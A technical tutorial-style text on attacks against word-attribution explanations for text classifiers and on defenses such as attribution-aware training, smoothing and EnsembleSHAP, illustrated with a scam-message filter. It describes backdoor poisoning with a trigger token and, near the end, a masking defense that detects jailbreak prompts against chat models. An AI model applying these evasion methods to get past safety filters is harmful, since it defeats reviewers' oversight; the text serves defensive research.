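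Attribution robustness describes how much the word scores can change while the label stays the same. With $A(x)$ as the attributions for a text *x*, $S(x)$ as its perturbation set and *d* as a distance between two lists of scores, the largest possible change is

$$D(x) = \max_{x' \in S(x),\; f(x') = f(x)} d\big(A(x'), A(x)\big)$$

Ivankay and colleagues subtract this number from 1, so that a higher value means more robust highlights. Their distance is $(1 - \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the scores rise and fall together, 0.5 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if the pattern is exactly reversed. As with labels, a weak attack makes the highlights look more robust than they are.

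The choice of distance matters a great deal. Suppose the rental website's filter labels "Pay the deposit today and I will post the keys" a scam and highlights the three highest-scoring words. The table gives invented scores for the five main words after each of two substitutions for "post", neither of which changes the "scam" label.

| | Original | "Mail" for "post" | "Courier" for "post" |
|---|---|---|---|
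| deposit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| pay | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| today | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| keys | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| post, mail or courier | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highlights, in order | deposit, pay, today | deposit, pay, keys | today, pay, keys |
| Top-three overlap | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Rank-biased overlap | | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | −0.20 |

Top-three overlap is the same for both edits, although "mail" only makes two words with nearly equal scores swap places, which hardly affects the reviewer, while "courier" makes the most important word disappear. The correlation distinguishes the two cases, and so does rank-biased overlap, which compares the first word of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and gives more weight to the top of the list. The table uses weights of 4, 2 and 1. For "courier", the lists have different first words but share one of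 the first two and two of the first three, so the score is (4 × 0 + 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 2/3)/7 = 0.24.

Comparing highlighted words can also register a change where readers would see none. If "now" replaces "today" and gets the same score, the highlights stay in the same places in the message, but the two word lists have one fewer word in common. Comparing positions instead of words avoids this problem, as long as the attacker only substitutes words.

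### TextExplanationFooler and TEA

Ivankay and colleagues' attack, TextExplanationFooler, follows TextFooler's steps but ranks words by how much the attributions change when it blanks out each one. It tries up to 15 near-synonyms per word.

The experiments covered five collections of news and reviews and six models: a convolutional network, two LSTMs, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The attributions were saliency maps, integrated gradients and attention weights, which a network's attention layers give to each word. The attack could replace up to 40% of the words. It lowered the correlation between the original and new attributions more than random synonyms did in every combination tested. No model was clearly more robust for saliency maps or integrated gradients, but the transformers' attention weights were more robust.

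Some texts needed very few edits. In one short film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation to 0.18. The choice of substitute mattered more than the choice of which word to replace, since picking words in random order and then finding the best substitute for each worked almost as well as the full attack.

An attacker does not even need access to the model. Ivankay and colleagues attacked half of each test set, listed the most frequent replacements, and applied the list to the other half. The list for film reviews replaces "movie" with "cinematographic" and "good" with "decent". These fixed lists still lowered the correlation, although less than a fresh search did. A scammer could reuse such a list for every message, but words like "cinematographic" would look odd to a reader.

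The successor, TEA (TransformerExplanationAttack), addresses the odd wording. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, take substitutes from a language model that fills gaps in sentences. They also divide the change in attributions by the change in the text:

$$k(x) = \max_{x' \in S(x),\; f(x') = f(x)} \frac{d\big(A(x'), A(x)\big)}{d_{\text{text}}(x', x)}$$

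A high *k* means that a small edit to the text can change the highlights a lot. TextExplanationFooler changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key", and the correlation between the highlights before and after the edit was 0.6. TEA changed the same sentence to "hit the delete key", and the correlation was −0.05.

Ivankay and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same five collections, using 16 combinations of model and attribution method for most of them. TEA changed the attributions more and wrote more fluent text. When text change was measured by sentence similarity, TEA's *k*, summed over the range of word budgets, was 30–50% higher than the other attack's for most combinations.

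The ratio has weaknesses. If a similarity score rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the text distance halves and *k* doubles, even if the highlights are exactly the same. The similarity score can also stay high when the meaning changes. TEA turned the headline "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" into "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", which scored 0.97 out of 1. The new headline is about something else, so it is reasonable for its highlights to differ.

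### LIME changes without an attack

LIME's random copies make its highlights vary even when nobody edits the text. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) measured this by comparing LIME's explanation made with the default 5,000 copies to explanations of the same text made with 1,000 to 7,000 copies. The average similarity was 84% for short descriptions of symptoms and 71.5% for IMDB reviews.

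Researchers who ignore this variation will attribute it to the attack. Burger and colleagues criticize an earlier study for using only 500 copies per explanation and for letting the attack replace the highest-scoring words, which automatically changes the list of highlights. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) also warns that such a design may underestimate LIME's stability. The similarity measure can add to the problem. When Burger and colleagues simulated 50,000 reorderings of a list of 50 words, rank-biased overlap gave graded scores, while the other measures scored more than half of the reorderings as having no similarity.

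The XAIFooler attack leaves the top words alone and replaces at most about 10% of the others, using rank-biased overlap to choose the substitutes. For IMDB reviews, the table shows the average share of LIME's top five words that stayed in the top five.

| Model | No edit, new LIME run | Random substitutions | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| BERT | 83% | 80% | 72% |
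| RoBERTa | 82% | 78% | 72% |

For BERT, the attack pushed out an average of 1.4 of the five highlighted words, but rerunning LIME without the attack pushed out 0.85. The attack itself therefore added only about half a word, so reporting the 72% alone makes it look much more powerful than it is.

On some texts, the highlights change much more than average. In a patient's description of symptoms, XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently", and "joint" (from "joint pain") dropped from third place to eleventh. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together and gives them a single score, and the attack exploited this on a tweet that a hate-speech filter had flagged. It replaced "think" with "thinking", which was already in the tweet, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first, above "liberals" and "israeli". A scammer could repeat a harmless word in the same way.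 The website can avoid this by scoring each position separately.

Using more altered copies of the message can reduce LIME's own variation, with diminishing returns beyond a certain number. Fixing the random seed makes two runs on the same message identical, but it hides how uncertain the ranking is without making either run more accurate.

### Training the model to keep its attributions

A developer can also train the classifier so that its attributions change less. The simplest way is ordinary adversarial training, which protects the labels and often makes the attributions more stable too. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) compared this method on medical text with training aimed directly at the attributions.

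DARE (DomainAdaptiveAREstimator) is the attack they used. It works much like TEA but takes its substitutes from language models trained on suitable text, such as medical abstracts, and uses gradients to rank the words. The defense is a version of FAR (framework for training robust attributions), which they had developed for images. In each training step, FAR searches for the allowed text that does the most combined damage to the label and the attributions:

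$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in S(x)} \Big[(1-\gamma)\, L(\theta, x', y) + \gamma\, d\big(A(x'), A(x)\big)\Big]$$

It then adjusts the model to reduce both kinds of damage:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[(1-\delta)\, L(\theta, x^{*}, y) + \delta\, d\big(A(x^{*}), A(x)\big)\Big]$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set how much the attributions count. With both at 0, this is ordinary adversarial training.

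The researchers trained models to identify hallmarks of cancer in research abstracts, predict ratings from patients' drug reviews, and assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They then attacked each model with DARE. The second column of numbers gives the average cosine similarity between the original and attacked attributions, which is 1 for the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the model finds).

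| Texts | Training | Clean accuracy | Attribution similarity under DARE | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 95% | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| | Adversarial | 94% | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| | FAR | 92% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 90% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| | Adversarial | 92% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| | FAR | 92% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 92% | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| | Adversarial | 90% | 0.00 | 0.60 |

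These similarities are for integrated gradients, the method FAR used in training. Other methods also benefited. On the cancer abstracts, for example, similarity rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for attention weights, although it reached only 0.24 for DeepLIFT, another method that traces a score back to the input.

Accuracy did not fall on the drug reviews. It fell by three points on the cancer abstracts, but that figure understates the loss, because each abstract can have any of ten hallmarks and a model that usually predicts "no" can still score well on accuracy. Precision fell from 78% to 62%, so the share of predicted hallmarks that were wrong rose from 22% to 38%. A similar loss in the message filter would put many more honest messages in the reviewers' queue.

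There are no FAR results for the discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words. Ivankay and colleagues warn that FAR needs a lot of memory because training must store the calculations from several passes through the network. FAR also requires differentiable attributions, and it would be impractical with LIME, which needs thousands of model calls for each explanation.

The measured gains probably overstate the protection. FAR used DARE to find its training texts, and the test used DARE again. The researchers say that a stronger attack may still succeed. The attack could also replace at most 5% of the words, with five substitutes for each. That is one word in a 20-word message, while the website's specification lets a scammer replace every word that has a listed substitute.

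### Averaging the attributions

Another defense leaves the model alone and averages its attributions over many slightly altered copies of the input. With *g* as the original attribution method and $\eta$ as random noise, the averaged attribution is

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[g(x + \eta)\big]$$

An attack that relies on a sharp local change in the gradients then has less effect, because most copies lie outside the affected spot.

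Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, tested averaging on small photographs. For an ordinary model, averaging raised the rank correlation between integrated gradients before and after an attack from 0.17 to 0.38. For three models already trained for robustness, it lowered the correlation slightly, for example from 0.51 to 0.45. Averaging may therefore add little to a classifier with adversarial training.

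For text, the system can add the noise to the word vectors or make copies with random synonyms or missing words. More copies give a more precise estimate of the average, but they don't stop an attacker from shifting the average itself. This is also why LIME remains open to attack even with unlimited copies.

### A flawed certificate for averaged images

Wang and Kong also derived a lower limit on the similarity between the averaged attributions of an image and those of any altered version whose pixel values differ from the original's by a total Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$. Each average is taken over noisy copies drawn from a ball of radius *r* around the image. The balls around the original and altered images overlap if $\epsilon$ is less than 2*r*. As with SAFER's synonym pools, only the copies outside the overlap can make the two averages differ.

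If *M* is the largest possible size of the attributions, $V_S$ the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to only one of the two, the average can shift by at most $a = M V_U / V_S$. Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine similarity is at least

$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + a^2}}$$

This formula assumes that the worst shift is at right angles to the original average, but a shift of the same length that also points partly backward can lower the similarity more. For example, if the original average is (1, 0) and the largest shift has length 0.8, the formula gives a minimum similarity of 0.78. But a shift of (−0.64, 0.48), which also has length 0.8, moves the average to (0.36, 0.48) and lowers the similarity to 0.60. If the shift can be longer than the original average, it can reverse the average's direction.

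The correct limit is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$, and it applies only when *a* is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$. In the published formula, this means *T* must be above 0.71. Wang and Kong's limits run from 0.30 to 0.64 for handwritten digits and from 0.17 to 0.30 for photographs, so the corrected formula gives no guarantee at those values. None of their 200,000 attacked digit images broke the published limit, which suggests but doesn't prove that real attributions are more stable than the worst case.

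### Certifying single pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel instead of the whole attribution map. They make 100 noisy copies of an image and record whether each pixel is among the top *K*% in each copy. If a clear enough majority of copies agree, the system labels the pixel important or unimportant. Otherwise, it marks the pixel as undecided. A certified pixel keeps its label under any change to the image shorter than a certain distance. This distance comes from the same formula as in CISS, with the required majority as the vote share. With a noise standard deviation of 0.15 and a required majority of 75%, the distance is 0.10 at 99.9% confidence. The approach works with any attribution method, and they tested it with twelve on five image classifiers.

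A distance of 0.10 is tiny, since changing a single color value by 0.10 reaches that limit. An attacker can still make harmful changes to an image within that distance by spreading them over thousands of pixels. Replacing a word moves its vector a long way, so neither this certificate nor Wang and Kong's applies directly to word substitutions. Both sets of experiments cover only images.

### A certificate that researchers tried on text

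In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) present a method that certifies that the highlighted words are enough to keep the label, but it does not take the attacker's substitutions into account. They tested it on images and on a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of tweets.

The certificate has two forms. Incremental stability means that the label the model gives to the highlighted words alone must stay the same when up to *r* of the other words are added back. Decremental stability means that the label it gives to the full text must stay the same when up to *r* unhighlighted words are removed.

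To get these guarantees, the system makes copies that keep each word with probability $\lambda$ and averages the model's probabilities over them. A word that appears in only a quarter of the copies can change the average by at most a quarter. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the averages for the top two labels, the certificate covers

$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

words, rounded down. With $\lambda$ at 1/4 and averages of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives one word. With $\lambda$ at 1/8 it gives three. Xue and colleagues link the random choices so that only 64 different patterns of missing words can occur. The system can run all of them, so the certificate is exact.

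The system also removes highlighted words at random. If it kept each of three highlighted words independently with probability 1/4, about 42% of the copies would contain none of them. The model would then have to label many empty messages as scams to reach an average of 0.9. A certified explanation may therefore need many more than three words. In the experiments, SHAP tended to need the fewest words and plain gradients the most, but the differences were small.

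A probabilistic version is easier to satisfy. The builder picks the extra words at random and measures how often the label holds, instead of requiring it to hold for every choice. About 1,060 random choices are enough to estimate this frequency to within five percentage points at 99% confidence, for any model. The estimate reflects typical choices of words, but it gives little information about the worst one.

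Neither version guarantees that the highlights stay the same when "courier" replaces "post". That edit creates a new message with its own attributions, and a certificate for the old message doesn't cover them.

### Voting on the highlights

SAFER's proof can fill this gap in principle, because it works for any yes-or-no result on a copy, not only for labels. The website could make copies with random synonyms, find the top three positions for "scam" in each, and highlight the positions that appear in more than half of these lists. If the allowed substitutions can affect at most a share $q_X$ of the copies, a position's share of the votes can change by at most $q_X$. A position stays highlighted under every allowed substitution if its share is above

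$$\tfrac{1}{2} + q_X$$

In the SAFER example with six replaceable words, $q_X$ is 0.265. A position, such as that of "deposit", would need to be in the top three in more than 76.5% of the copies, plus a margin for sampling error. Each copy contributes three votes, so at most five positions can get votes from more than half of the copies.

The system would need to explain the prediction for each of perhaps 5,000 altered copies of a message. That is feasible with gradients, but LIME with its default settings would need 25 million model calls per message. The highlights would also describe how the model treats the altered copies. This is appropriate if the filter classifies by voting over such copies, but with an ordinary classifier the highlights would explain a slightly different system. EnsembleSHAP, covered in the next section, deals with edits that change the label.

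### When the highlights should change

Stable highlights can be wrong. If "courier" really made the model rely on "today" instead of "deposit", the new highlights would be faithful, and a defense that kept "deposit" highlighted would mislead the reviewer. A network can reach the same label in more than one way, so Ivankay and colleagues' assumption that similar texts with the same label should have similar explanations may not always hold.

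Useless highlights can also easily be stable. A program that marks "deposit" and "pay" in every message is perfectly stable, whatever the model does. Anani and colleagues found a similar problem with two gradient methods applied to the last layer of an image classifier. The methods had some of the highest shares of certified pixels, but they produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every picture. When the researchers put four images in a grid and used the methods to find the pixels that supported the label of one of them, the methods pointed to the right image no more often than chance.

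Whether stability reduces faithfulness depends on what the defense changes. Attribution-aware training changes the model. If it succeeds, the highlights stay the same because the classifier treats "post" and "courier" alike, which also benefits the filter. Reducing LIME's variation between runs doesn't hide a change in the model either, since the text and model are the same in each run. Averaging the attributions of an unchanged model is riskier because it can hide a real difference between two messages.

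Under attribution-aware training, a network might learn to keep its gradients steady without changing which words it depends on. The DARE experiments don't rule this out, because Ivankay and colleagues did not test faithfulness. Comparing the highlights with those of a second method wouldn't resolve the question, because attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

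The website can test directly which words the model uses by deleting them. Suppose the altered message has a "scam" score of 0.95. If the score falls to 0.40 without "deposit", the model still depends on that word, and highlights that omit it are wrong. If the score stays at 0.94, the highlights may be right, and the developer should find out why one harmless substitution changed what the model uses. The site should also delete random words for comparison, because garbling a message can lower the score by itself. It should delete words in pairs too, because the model may use both "pay" and "deposit" but need only one of them to keep the score high.

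## Making highlights expose the words that changed the prediction

Highlights should stay stable only while the label stays the same. If a scammer's edit changes the label, the highlights should change to show the edit. In "Forward the deposit today or lose the flat", for example, they should include "forward", the word that caused the classifier to miss the scam, and not only "today" and "flat".

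### Attacks that leave the explanation looking normal

In *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger classify attacks by their effect on the prediction and the explanation. Explanation-preserving attacks keep the explanation as close as possible to the original. Dual attacks change both the prediction and the explanation, which lets the attacker choose a misleading explanation.

Researchers first built such attacks for images. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) describes one called ADV², which searches for a wrong label and penalizes any difference between the old and new explanations. Its inventors suggested this works because an explanation method usually captures only part of a classifier's behavior. Other attacks place a small patch on the image and keep it out of the highlighted area, much as a scammer would want to keep "forward" out of the highlights. *Exposing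 Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports similar results for measurements over time, such as heart recordings. Its attack forced a chosen label on four benchmarks while the explanation still matched the original class.

In *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) present an attack on text classifiers that changes single characters in words the explanation already ranks highly. It stops if the ranking changes too much. They tested it on seven classifiers, with SHAP, saliency maps and LIME as explanations. Depending on the classifier and explanation method, it changed the label of 60–79% of the film-review sentences and 45–81% of the questions from Yahoo! Answers. In the film-review sentences, it altered about two characters on average.

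The words altered in this attack were highlighted before the change and still are, so the attack relies on the reviewer overlooking a small misspelling. The rental website could mark any highlighted word that contains unusual characters or isn't in its dictionary. The attacker also needs to see the highlights to choose which words to alter, so the site shouldn't show them to the people who send messages. An attack is more dangerous when the word that changed the prediction isn't highlighted at all, because the reviewer then has no reason to look at it.

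### Why stable highlights don't help

Attribution robustness compares only texts with the same label. Noppel and Wressnegger explain the restriction with a picture whose label changes from "dog" to "cat". The new explanation is for the label "cat", so it should be allowed to differ from the old one. A model's attributions can therefore be perfectly robust by this measure and still highlight none of the words that change a label.

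Requiring highlights to stay the same even when an edit changes the label would help an attacker who wants to change the label without changing the explanation. If an edited scam were labeled "ordinary", the system would still have to show the original scam's highlights.

A label certificate does help. For messages without one, the highlights are the reviewer's main chance of noticing an edit.

*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) tests how faithful explanations are by using edits that change the label, including word and character substitutions. A reviewer, though, needs the highlights to show which words changed the prediction, not just to respond to the edit. Highlights that move from "send" and "deposit" to "today" and "flat" have changed a lot but still leave "forward" unmarked.

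### Scoring a word by the votes of its copies

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, give a method designed to highlight the altered words. It works with classifiers such as RanMASK, which hide most of the words in each copy of a text and take a vote. EnsembleSHAP looks at the copies in which a given word is visible and counts how many of them voted for the final label. If the text has *d* words, the score of word *i* is

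$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\, P\big(\text{a copy votes for the final label} \mid \text{it contains word } i\big)$$

Suppose a text has four words, A, B, C and D, and each copy keeps two of them, which gives six possible copies. The classifier votes for the label on AB, AC, AD and BC, and against it on BD and CD.

| Word | Copies that contain it | Votes for the label | EnsembleSHAP score | Shapley value |
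|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB, AC, AD | 3 of 3 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| B | AB, BC, BD | 2 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| C | AC, BC, CD | 2 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| D | AD, BD, CD | 1 of 3 | 0.083 | −0.236 |

The four scores add up to 0.667, the label's share of the vote. The scores always add up to that share because each vote for the label is divided equally among the words in that copy.

The Shapley values in the last column treat the vote as a coin toss when fewer than two words are available. They rank the words in the same order, and Wang and Jia prove that this is true for any text. A word's Shapley value rises with the number of winning copies that contain the word and falls with the number that don't. Since the total number of winning copies is fixed, a word that appears in more of them is missing from fewer.

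The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret than their order. D has a positive score even though its presence makes the label less likely, as its negative Shapley value shows. Copies with D vote for the label less often than copies in general, so D's score is below the average of 0.167. A reviewer can make the same comparison for each word. If the site always highlights the top three words of a short message, some of them may have contributed nothing, even if their scores are positive.

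The method needs no extra model calls because the classifier has already collected the votes. Calculating the scores takes about 0.03 seconds per text. By contrast, LIME would need the classifier to take a new vote on every version of the text it tests.

With a small sample, some words appear in more copies than others by chance. Dividing each word's score by the number of copies that contain it, as the formula implies, corrects for this. In a test with 200 copies per text, the correction made the explanations more faithful. Deleting the highest-scoring 20% of words changed the label of 87% of attacked film-review sentences, up from 82% without the correction.

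### Why an altered word has to gain votes

Changing a word affects only the copies in which that word is visible. To change the prediction from "scam" to "ordinary", the attacker has to get enough of these copies labeled "ordinary", and each one that is raises the altered word's score for that label. Wang and Jia use this to prove that, under certain conditions, the highlights must include some of the altered words, a guarantee they call certified detection.

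For example, suppose each copy of a 20-word scam keeps four words, and the classifier labels 65% of the copies "scam" and 35% "ordinary". An attacker who changes one word must raise the "ordinary" share by at least 15 percentage points to overturn the majority. The changed word appears in only 20% of the copies, so the classifier must now label at least three quarters of those copies "ordinary".

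An unaltered word can also gain votes, but only in the 3/19 (16%) of its copies that also contain the altered word. If the third-highest unaltered word had "ordinary" votes in 45% of its copies before the attack, it can have them in at most 61% afterward. That is below 75%, so at most two unaltered words can score higher than the altered one, and the altered word must be among the top three.

With *k* words kept in each copy, *T* words altered and $\Delta$ as the lead of the correct label before the attack, the altered words' average share of votes for the new label is at least

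$$\frac{d}{kT} \cdot \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

An unaltered word's share can rise by at most

$$1 - \binom{d-1-T}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{d-1}{k-1}$$

The table applies these two limits to the 20-word message, assuming that the third-highest unaltered word starts ten percentage points above the average for "ordinary". The middle column gives the lead at which masking guarantees that the label won't change.

| Words changed | Lead that protects the label | Lead that puts an altered word in the top three |
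|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Impossible | 0.77 |
| 4 | Impossible | Impossible |

Certified detection therefore covers some messages whose labels an attacker can change. With a lead of 0.6, the label is safe from one change but not from two. If two changes switch the label to "ordinary", at least one of the altered words will be highlighted.

The guarantee is weak when the vote is close. Suppose 55% of the copies of the same message vote "scam", including every copy that contains "send". If replacing "send" with "forward" makes just over a quarter of the copies with that word vote "ordinary", the label changes. But "forward" still has a much lower share of "ordinary" votes than the average word, so it isn't highlighted. The label changed because the swap removed evidence of a scam, which let the other words tip the vote to "ordinary". TextFooler replaces words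 like "send" first.

### Certified detection rates

Wang and Jia's full theorem gives the minimum number of altered words that must appear among the top *e* words. They divide this minimum by the total number of altered words and average the result over the test texts to get a certified detection rate. For example, if an attacker alters two words in every text and the theorem guarantees that at least one of them appears in the top *e*, the rate is 50%.

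They calculated these rates for SST-2, IMDB and AG News, using 10,000 copies per text, 80% of the words masked and 99% confidence. The rates rise when the system highlights more words and fall when the attacker changes more words. More copies help because they give more precise estimates. Masking a larger share of the words helps because each altered word then appears in fewer copies, so the attacker has to change a larger share of those copies' votes. But heavy masking made RanMASK much less accurate on short film reviews.

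In tests on pictures divided into small squares, the method had to place the altered squares among the top 5% it highlighted. Its success rate was 86–96% for one altered square and 63–84% for five, depending on the image collection. The classifiers saw only 5% of the squares in each masked copy of a picture. That much masking would make many short messages unreadable, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on text.

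A high rate can also include texts whose labels no attack could have changed. If the lead is large enough to protect the label, the theorem's condition also holds, and the text seems to count as fully detected. Calculating the rate separately for texts without a label certificate would show how much the highlights add.

### Two gaps in the proof

The proof relies on the new label gaining at least half of the old label's lead. That is true with two labels but can fail with more. Suppose 45% of the copies of a news item vote "sports", 40% "business" and 15% "world". The attacker changes one word, and 10% of all copies switch from "sports" to "world". "Business" now wins with 40%, without gaining any votes. If none of the copies with the altered word vote "business", the word gets a score of zero for the new label and comes last in the ranking.

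The theorem therefore doesn't establish the rates for AG News, which has four labels, or for the image collections, which have at least ten. A safe replacement for $\Delta/2$ is $\Delta$ minus the share of copies that contain an altered word. In the 20-word example with one change, this lowers the guaranteed gain from 0.15 to 0.10.

The proof's other gap arises when two or more words are changed, even with only two labels. The proof adds the gain to the scores that the altered words had before the attack. But if copies containing several altered words switch away from the new label, they lower those words' scores by more than the proof allows for. The limits in the previous table avoid this problem because they don't count the altered words' earlier scores. A website that sorts messages into "scam" and "ordinary" can use those limits safely.

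### Results against TextFooler and a backdoor

Wang and Jia tested EnsembleSHAP on a masking classifier that used BERT as its base classifier and hid 80% of the words in each of 1,000 copies of a text. They used 200 texts from each dataset, and the classifier's clean accuracy was 79.0% on SST-2, 85.5% on IMDB and 91.0% on AG News.

They attacked it in two ways. The first was TextFooler without its usual check that the sentence keeps its meaning, which succeeded on 92.0% of the texts in SST-2, 56.0% in IMDB and 87.5% in AG News. The second was a backdoor, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data so that a particular word later triggers a wrong label. The researchers added the meaningless string "cf" to 10% of the training texts, then inserted it three times into each test text. This attack succeeded at least 92% of the time on every collection.

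The table reports faithfulness as the share of texts whose label changed when the 10% of words with the highest scores were deleted.

| Texts | Explanation | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | EnsembleSHAP | 36.5% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| | Shapley values | 32.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| TextFooler | EnsembleSHAP | 68.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| | Shapley values | 60.0% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
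| Backdoor | EnsembleSHAP | 40.0% | 81.0% | 73.5% |
| | Shapley values | 38.0% | 52.0% | 72.5% |

The 98% on attacked IMDB reviews is impressive, but it doesn't mean that EnsembleSHAP found nearly all of the altered words. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which probably leaves the wrong label with a narrow majority. Deleting a few words that support that label can then reverse the result, even if the attacker didn't change those words.

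A more direct test is recall, the share of altered words that appear in the highlights. The next table gives recall with the ten highest-scoring words as the highlights, only for texts on which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Collection | Average words changed or inserted | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | SST-2 | 3 | 100% | 98.7% |
| | IMDB | 3 | 93.2% | 60.8% |
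| | AG News | 3 | 98.3% | 93.6% |
| TextFooler | SST-2 | 2.47 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| | IMDB | 14.31 | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| | AG News | 10.98 | 52.9% | 52.3% |

EnsembleSHAP is clearly better than Shapley values at finding the backdoor words in long reviews. With five highlights, its recall on IMDB was 89.2%, compared with 49.1%. Against TextFooler, the two methods are nearly equal on SST-2 and AG News, and the differences are too small to mean much with at most 200 texts.

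The highlights on IMDB would help a reviewer more than the 29.4% suggests. Ten highlights can't cover all of 14 altered words, and a single strange word may be enough to raise suspicion. In one review, for example, TextFooler changed "terrific" to "howling" and "wins the game" to "profits the plot". On average, 34% of the highlighted words in these reviews were altered, although TextFooler had changed only about 6% of all the words. On SST-2, ten words are about half of an average sentence, so even random highlights would find about half of the altered words.

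### What the comparison leaves open

The Shapley values and LIME scores in these experiments explain the base classifier, while EnsembleSHAP explains the vote. The test deletes words and counts how often the vote changes, which favors EnsembleSHAP. Wang and Jia chose this comparison because the other methods would need far too many model calls to explain the smoothed classifier. The results show that EnsembleSHAP is the better choice for a given amount of computation, but not that its way of scoring words is better in general.

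Some alternatives perform almost as well as EnsembleSHAP. On unaltered IMDB reviews, deleting the tenth of the words that ContextCite highlighted changed the label in 56% of cases, compared with 60% for EnsembleSHAP. On SST-2, the two methods were equal when the researchers deleted a fifth of the words.

A larger problem is that none of the attacks, in the main experiments or the appendices, was designed to keep words out of the highlights. TextFooler and the backdoor were designed only to change the label. TextFooler even selected words by their effect on the base classifier, because ranking them by their effect on the vote would have taken too long. The results therefore show how well EnsembleSHAP finds edits that weren't designed to avoid the highlights. The theorem is the only evidence that it works against an attacker who deliberately spreads the effect over many words.

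The theorem covers only a few altered words. Wang and Jia's additional plots for text show certified rates for one, two and three changes, while TextFooler changed an average of 14 words per IMDB review. The guarantee also doesn't cover inserted words, so the good results against the backdoor have been measured but not proven. A classifier that uses random deletion instead of masking could score its words in the same way, but certified detection would need a new proof.

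### Longer messages and large language models

Wang and Jia also applied EnsembleSHAP to a defense that protects chat models from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The defense makes copies of a prompt with different parts masked and rejects the prompt if more than 10% of the copies look harmful. EnsembleSHAP can show which words caused the rejection. For one type of jailbreak, 43% of EnsembleSHAP's ten highest-scoring words belonged to the harmful request hidden in the prompt, compared with 34% for LIME. For another type, the two methods were almost equal, at 66% and 65%.

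With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they reduced the number of copies to 200 and scored ten-word segments instead of single words. Deleting the highest-scoring 20% of segments changed the decision for 88% of prompts from one attack and 94% from another. The rental website could do the same with long messages if it used a large language model as its base classifier. A highlighted segment is less precise than a single word, but a reviewer can read ten words quickly.

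### Checking messages whose original is unknown

The certificate starts from the original message, which a live filter doesn't have. The site can still calculate certified detection rates for known scams before deployment. For received messages, it can apply the same argument in reverse.

Suppose the site receives a 50-word message and keeps ten words in each copy, and the classifier labels 65% of the copies "ordinary". If the message was classified as a scam before someone replaced one word, at most half of the original's copies were labeled "ordinary". Copies that contain the new word and are labeled "ordinary" must therefore make up at least 15% of all copies. The new word appears in 20% of the copies, so at least 75% of those must be labeled "ordinary". The site can highlight every word that reaches 75%, and the replacement will be among them, apart from sampling error. If the scammer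 replaced two words, the threshold falls to 37.5%, and most words in the message will probably reach it.

A clever scammer would aim for an "ordinary" majority just above 50%, where the threshold falls almost to zero and any word could be the one that changed the prediction. The site should therefore send messages with narrow "ordinary" majorities to a reviewer, regardless of which words are highlighted. Reviewers should also see the words with the lowest scores for "ordinary", because those words still point to a scam.

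## Classifiers that see only the words they highlight

EnsembleSHAP scores the words after the classifier has voted, whereas a select-then-predict model selects the text before it predicts. Its selector picks a few words or sentences as the rationale, and its predictor receives only the rationale and outputs the label, so the highlights show the predictor's entire input.

### Selecting before classifying

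*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes the original design, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016. For each word of a text *x*, the selector *R* outputs a 1 to keep it or a 0 to hide it. With *C* as the predictor, the label is

$$\hat{y} = C(z \odot x), \qquad z = R(x)$$

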